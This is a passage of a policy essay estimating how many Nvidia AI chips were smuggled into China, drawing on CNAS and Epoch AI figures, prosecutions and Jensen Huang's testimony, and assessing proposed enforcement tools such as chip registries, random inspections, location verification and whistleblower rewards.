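The training share is probably higher because Nvidia cut the H20's processing power to meet the US threshold but kept its memory fast. The H20 is therefore poor for training but fairly good for inference, so legal imports make up more of the inference total.

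At the median estimate, about nine-tenths of the training compute that China acquired that year came from sources other than smuggling. Some of it was legal because of where BIS had set the threshold, and some came through an unlisted customer of TSMC. Even perfect enforcement against smugglers would have stopped none of it. The smuggled share would be higher if Huawei turned fewer of its TSMC dies into working chips than the paper assumes. Grunewald and Fist expected the share to grow after Washington restricted the H20 in April 2025.

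### Epoch AI's count

The research group Epoch AI made a larger estimate in April 2026. Its *Diversion and resale* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent measures processing performance, so one newer Blackwell chip counts as more than one. The median would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

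Epoch AI used two methods to reach this figure. For the one based on resales, its researchers multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each one sold. They took the 2024 ranges for both numbers from the CNAS paper and thank Grunewald and Fist for comments, so this method can't serve as an independent check on CNAS.

Epoch AI built a database of chips that prosecutors or journalists say were diverted or missing. It covers about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly 25,000 of those chips seem to come from cases that the CNAS paper also used, including the $390 million Singapore case. Epoch AI then lowered the total to account for allegations that might be wrong or exaggerated, and raised it to account for undetected cases.

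The Supermicro prosecution and the Megaspeed case make up almost 90 percent of the database. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia had located about 86,000. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as missing, but they have not necessarily gone to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The correction for undetected cases matters even more. Epoch AI assumes that reporters and investigators have found about a quarter of the trade, so it multiplies the known amount by four. The assumption draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI gives a range of 10 to 80 percent for the share found.

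For 2024, the year both groups studied, the results are close:

| Smuggled in 2024 | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, median | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 90 percent interval | 17,000 to 772,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| H100-equivalents, median | 103,000 | 159,000 |

Most of the new evidence concerns 2025, however. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 280,000 chips that year, many of them Blackwells. The Financial Times found sales worth more than $1 billion in about three months while the H20 was restricted. These findings support Grunewald and Fist's expectation that the trade would grow, but they are less useful for checking their 2024 estimate.

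### The prosecutions

The largest case became public in March 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from an American manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, and that the defendants arranged for large quantities to go to China. Prosecutors quantify the shipments to China only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went there. They also say the defendants tried to deceive the manufacturer's auditors and Commerce Department inspectors.

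The manufacturer is widely believed to be Super Micro, whose co-founder is one of the three defendants. Another defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). The co-founder denies the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea is strong evidence that there was a conspiracy, but it does not establish how much of the $2.5 billion reached China.

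This scheme looks much more like pathway two than pathway one, because a single company placed very large orders with a server maker. Grunewald and Fist gave pathway two only a 20 percent chance of being in use in 2024. But large schemes are more likely than small ones to attract prosecutors, so the cases that reach court may not be typical. The model's total may also be reasonable even if its breakdown of where the chips came from is wrong.

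Another case falls within the period CNAS modelled. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a California technology company. The US Department of Justice, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), accuses him of sending servers to China with false paperwork. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, dates the alleged scheme to 2023 and 2024 and describes one order of 27 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price and eight chips per server, $300 million would buy roughly 8,500 chips, or 6 percent of the CNAS median for 2024. If the charges are true, a scheme of that size stayed out of public view for about two years, and Epoch AI's April list did not include it. This gives some support to the assumption that public cases are only part of the trade.

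Courts have also confirmed smaller schemes. In December 2025, the US Department of Justice announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling, and that authorities had seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the same investigation (*U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*).

### Nvidia's denials and Huang's testimony

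For years, Jensen Huang and Nvidia said nobody was diverting the company's most advanced chips to China. When prosecutors charged three people over a separate, failed attempt to do so, an Nvidia spokesperson told The Daily Signal that the case showed the company's due diligence "works well".

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." This was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying to the public and investors. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

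He said Nvidia can't control where its chips end up because it sells them to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud providers. Grunewald and Fist had described the same chain in 2025, adding that US law gives exporters a reason not to look too closely, because criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations.

Huang also said that suspicions about Megaspeed began when it refused to let Nvidia staff inspect some servers still in their boxes, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). NPR reports that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, while The Straits Times reports that he first became aware of possible diversion in 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025, about two years after the company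 was founded. If the suspicions are right, this private blacklist had the same defect as a government one, because Nvidia added Megaspeed only after the chips had been diverted.

The testimony settles the dispute over whether smuggling happens but does little to narrow the estimates, because Huang's admission is as consistent with 20,000 chips a year as with several hundred thousand.

### DeepSeek and the gap between Chinese and American models

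The Chinese company DeepSeek released two strong language models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Grunewald and Fist disagree with the many commentators who took these models as proof that the chip controls had failed.

DeepSeek trained both models on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023 and which were only 10 to 30 percent less powerful than the chips available elsewhere, so the controls had barely affected DeepSeek. Better chips would also have produced even better models. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

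The point about timing is convincing but limited. DeepSeek's H800s show that BIS set its first threshold badly, but they reveal little about a stricter one. If the argument is right, Chinese models should also fall further behind as the H800s age and American labs move to newer chips. By late 2026, there had been time for at least some of this to happen.

By contrast, press reports for most of the year described a narrowing gap between US and Chinese AI models. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, did so in July, and ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) did so in September. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance difference at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. China Daily is a state newspaper, and a small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability when the tests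 have become easy for every leading model.

In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind their competitors. The causes he named included export controls and a crackdown on distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. If distillation had helped Chinese labs keep up, losing it could widen the gap even with the same supply of chips.

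The 2026 evidence so far does not show a steadily widening gap, but it does not refute Grunewald and Fist either, because they estimate that banned chips reached China throughout the period. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smuggling gave Chinese labs about 50% more compute than they would otherwise have had. The argument about timing is therefore hard to disprove, because its defenders can attribute a narrow gap to smuggled chips and a wide one to the controls. A proper test would compare each Chinese lab's results with the compute it had, but no public estimate is precise enough for that.

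## The enforcement tools CNAS authors propose, and their cost

BIS has no reliable record of where exported AI chips are supposed to be, so it can't easily tell when some have gone missing. Exporters are better placed to find out, but they risk criminal charges only for wilful violations. BIS can impose civil penalties on a company that didn't know it was breaking the rules, but is reportedly reluctant to. Grunewald and Fist note that in December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they ignore warning signs and diversion follows.

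In 2024 BIS had $55 million to enforce all its export controls, including those on chips. It had six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia and reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made more than twice the $55 million from three cases reported in the press. That estimate depends on dealers' mark-ups and is hard to reconcile with reports they also cite that smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones. The staffing figures are better evidence that BIS is outmatched.

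### A registry and random inspections

In its 2023 paper, CNAS proposed a registry of exported chips, with random inspections to check it. Owners would have to report when they resold, lost or destroyed a chip. Every two weeks, BIS would draw chip IDs at random and tell the owners to mail those chips to one of 30 US commercial offices worldwide. Staff there would check the ID, look for tampering and return the chip within a day or two. If a chip didn't arrive, BIS could investigate its current and previous owners, or temporarily bar the owner from buying more.

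Such a programme doesn't need to find every smuggled chip. It only has to show whether large-scale smuggling is going on, and the number of inspections this takes is

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S),

where *S* is the number of registered chips, *N* is the smallest number of missing chips that the programme should detect, and *p* is the required probability of drawing at least one of them. The chance that a single randomly drawn chip is not missing is 1 − N/S. The chance that all *n* are accounted for is (1 − N/S)ⁿ, and the formula gives the *n* at which this falls to 1 − p.

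If 10,000 of a million chips are missing and *p*, the chance of finding at least one missing chip, is set at 0.9, the number of inspections needed is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229. Repeating this every six months would take about 460 inspections a year. BIS made around 1,000 checks on exports of all kinds in 2021.

The first two rows below are CNAS's own cases, and the other two apply the same formula to different numbers:

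| Registered chips | Missing chips to detect | Inspections per half-year | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 229 | about 460 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | 2,301 | about 4,600 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 229 | about 460 |
| 1 million | 100 | 23,025 | about 46,000 |

CNAS rounds this to one chip in 2,000 each year, which gives 500 inspections for a million chips and 5,000 for ten million.

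The cost of detecting smuggling through random sampling depends on the proportion of chips that are missing. Sampling could have cheaply exposed smuggling on the scale that CNAS later estimated for 2024, even with ten million chips in the registry. But the goal in the same 2023 paper was to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, and random sampling could not confirm that at a reasonable cost.

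The budget is almost entirely fixed. CNAS allows $9.9 million for 33 staff, $800,000 a year for a stock of replacement chips and $120,000 for equipment. Each inspection adds about $200, so the total is $10.9 million for 500 inspections and $11.8 million for 5,000. A pilot that used some of BIS's existing checks might cost less than $1 million. Data centres would have to remove working chips from their servers, but they already replace failed ones, and CNAS expects inspections to require 10 to 100 times fewer swaps than failures do.

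These figures hold only if the draw is random, inspectors notice every missing chip they draw, and the registry is complete, since BIS can't draw a chip that nobody registered. If owners could explain away half of the missing chips, BIS would need twice as many inspections. CNAS relies on a deadline too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China unnoticed. That deadline would have to be very short, because a courier could fly from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur with a single chip in a day.

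### The 2025 proposals

Grunewald and Fist later proposed a lighter version of the registry, which they say BIS could introduce without more money or new powers. Anyone who transferred more than 100 controlled chips to a foreign owner or location would have to notify BIS within a month. The same rule would apply to later resales abroad, and BIS would keep the reports in a database. The threshold would spare small traders some paperwork, but smugglers could stay below it by splitting an order among several shell companies. Grunewald and Fist's own model of smuggling includes shell companies that buy in small quantities.

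They also want chip companies to check customers more carefully, and they put most of the responsibility on Nvidia. It has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, so it could refuse to supply server makers and distributors that don't make similar checks. Nvidia and other exporters would give BIS their plans in confidence, and BIS would periodically verify that the companies were following them.

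A single visit to a customer is not enough. In the $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, a Malaysian broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a local shell company with its own website and email address. The broker also rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips in case Nvidia staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

Intelligence agencies could map smuggling networks and warn BIS of shipments before they leave. BIS's intelligence unit mainly informs decisions on licence applications, and smugglers rarely apply for licences. Grunewald and Fist therefore propose a joint team of BIS enforcement staff and intelligence analysts. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement with Intelligence* (2025), a Lawfare article that CNAS republished in part, makes a similar argument. It says the agencies already cooperate case by case, and that policy trade-offs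 inside the government, more than technical limits, prevent more permanent cooperation.

Employees and business partners may know about a scheme long before BIS does. Grunewald and Fist would pay them for tips. Their model is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 people since its programme began, and their tips have helped it collect $7 billion to $22 billion in penalties. Foreigners could also claim rewards, since most violations probably happen abroad. Only cases worth at least $1 million would qualify.

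They would also allow *qui tam* lawsuits, in which a private person sues on the government's behalf and keeps part of the penalty. In fiscal year 2022, such suits brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

Finally, they asked Congress to grant the White House's request of $313 million for BIS in fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million. They calculate that fines on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year would cover the increase, or about $58,000 per chip. BIS may be unable to collect such fines from a shell company in Malaysia, but it can collect them from a company with assets in the United States, such as the disk-drive maker Seagate, which it fined $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei.

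### Location verification

The most technical of the 2025 proposals would let chips help to prove where they are. A trusted server in, say, Singapore sends a chip a query, or "ping", and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the query has to go out and come back. If the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no farther away than

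200 × t / 2 = 100t kilometres.

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,000 kilometres from Singapore, and therefore outside mainland China. Someone in Shenzhen could delay a reply and make the chip look farther away, but could not make the signal travel faster. The chip must also sign its reply with a secret key, or another computer in Singapore could answer for it. The method works less well near China. In Hanoi, for example, ordinary network delays could make it hard to tell a lawful chip from one across the border.

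Under Grunewald and Fist's plan, chip designers would set up the servers and add the feature through a firmware update, a change to the chip's built-in software. Buyers would verify each chip within a month of shipment and regularly afterwards. The system would show which chips had stopped responding, but it would not locate them or switch them off. Sales records would show who had bought and sold those chips.

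BIS could then refuse further exports to owners who failed to prove where their chips were. That would seriously threaten a cloud company that needs new chips every year, but not a shell company set up for a single order. The update would have little effect on chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install it.

*Secure, Governable Chips*, an earlier CNAS paper by Onni Aarne, Fist and Caleb Withers (January 2024), considered more ambitious uses of such features, including chips that would need a periodically renewed licence to keep working. It argued that commercial chips already had many of the necessary security functions, but that companies would have to strengthen them against determined attackers. A later CNAS paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, applied the idea to export enforcement.

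### Objections to tracking chips

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that requiring location features in American chips would create vulnerabilities and endanger the systems that use them. Grunewald and Fist say that the ping method reveals roughly where a chip is and gives the designer no access to other data. This addresses fears of spying better than fears of hacking, because a bug in the new firmware could do damage whatever the feature's purpose. A simple timed reply should be easier to secure than a remote off switch, which their proposal does not include.

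On privacy, they stress that owners would choose when to prove a chip's location, but owners would have little choice if BIS made proof a condition of importing chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a law on chip tracking, says ping-based checks protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. The checks would still reveal roughly where a company keeps its computers to the chip designer, and perhaps to BIS. Some foreign customers may dislike that even if nobody can see what the chips are doing.

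In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body, called the proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia is a member, but Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the tracking bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief also says Nvidia has reportedly built a location verification feature. The technical objection therefore looks weak, although a working feature could still be expensive to run across millions of chips in other companies' data centres.

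Some critics fear lost sales. Castro (2026) warns in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal* that sweeping new restrictions could weaken American chip companies and help their Chinese competitors, and recommends targeted enforcement instead. This argument is stronger against wider sales bans than against location checks, which are a form of targeted enforcement. Supporters of tracking expect it to increase exports, because BIS could approve sales to countries such as Malaysia with less fear that the chips would end up in China. The increase depends on BIS loosening its licensing in return.

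Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) objects more broadly that controls on chips and other hardware will not, on their own, stop China from developing advanced AI. Grunewald and Fist claim only that the controls constrain Chinese companies and would do so more effectively with better enforcement.

### What Congress and Nvidia had done by December 2026

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would originally have required location verification on restricted chips within six months. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged Super Micro's co-founder, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

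The committee's version was weaker. It gave the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", and location pings were only one option. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that another was "periodic" inspections, which need not be random. An owner who knew when the inspectors were coming could move chips before they arrived. CNAS's sampling calculation would not apply to inspections of that kind. Huizenga (2026) offered a later version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. It would first have the department assess which mechanisms would work.

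The bill gained momentum in November 2026, when Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia after reports of a relationship with a businesswoman whom US authorities suspect of spying for China. He disputes that she is a Chinese asset. Kilcrease and Vivek Chilukuri, of CNAS's technology programme, responded with the commentary *The Nvidia Scandal Is a Wake-Up Call for Congress*. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus in Congress to limit chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026).

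On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Banking Committee, backed adding three chip bills to the defence bill. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval needed. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, since senators were considering it in November along with two other bills. Another is the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet passed this one.

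The Senate has also acted on the whistleblower proposal. It unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in May 2026 and sent it to the House, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The bill would create a fund, financed by export penalties, to pay whistleblowers and investigate their tips. Grunewald and Fist had asked for private lawsuits as a separate measure.

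More tips would also mean more work for BIS, which Lawfare described in September 2025 as "chronically understaffed and underfunded". The same article notes that the administration's AI plan called for BIS to partner with the intelligence agencies but lacked details on how to do so.

Nvidia announced an expansion of its export-control compliance programmes before Huang's testimony to Congress (Bangura, 2026, *Nvidia announces new national security compliance programs*). Grunewald and Fist had warned that voluntary customer checks work only if companies carry them out well, so they wanted BIS to verify the checks.
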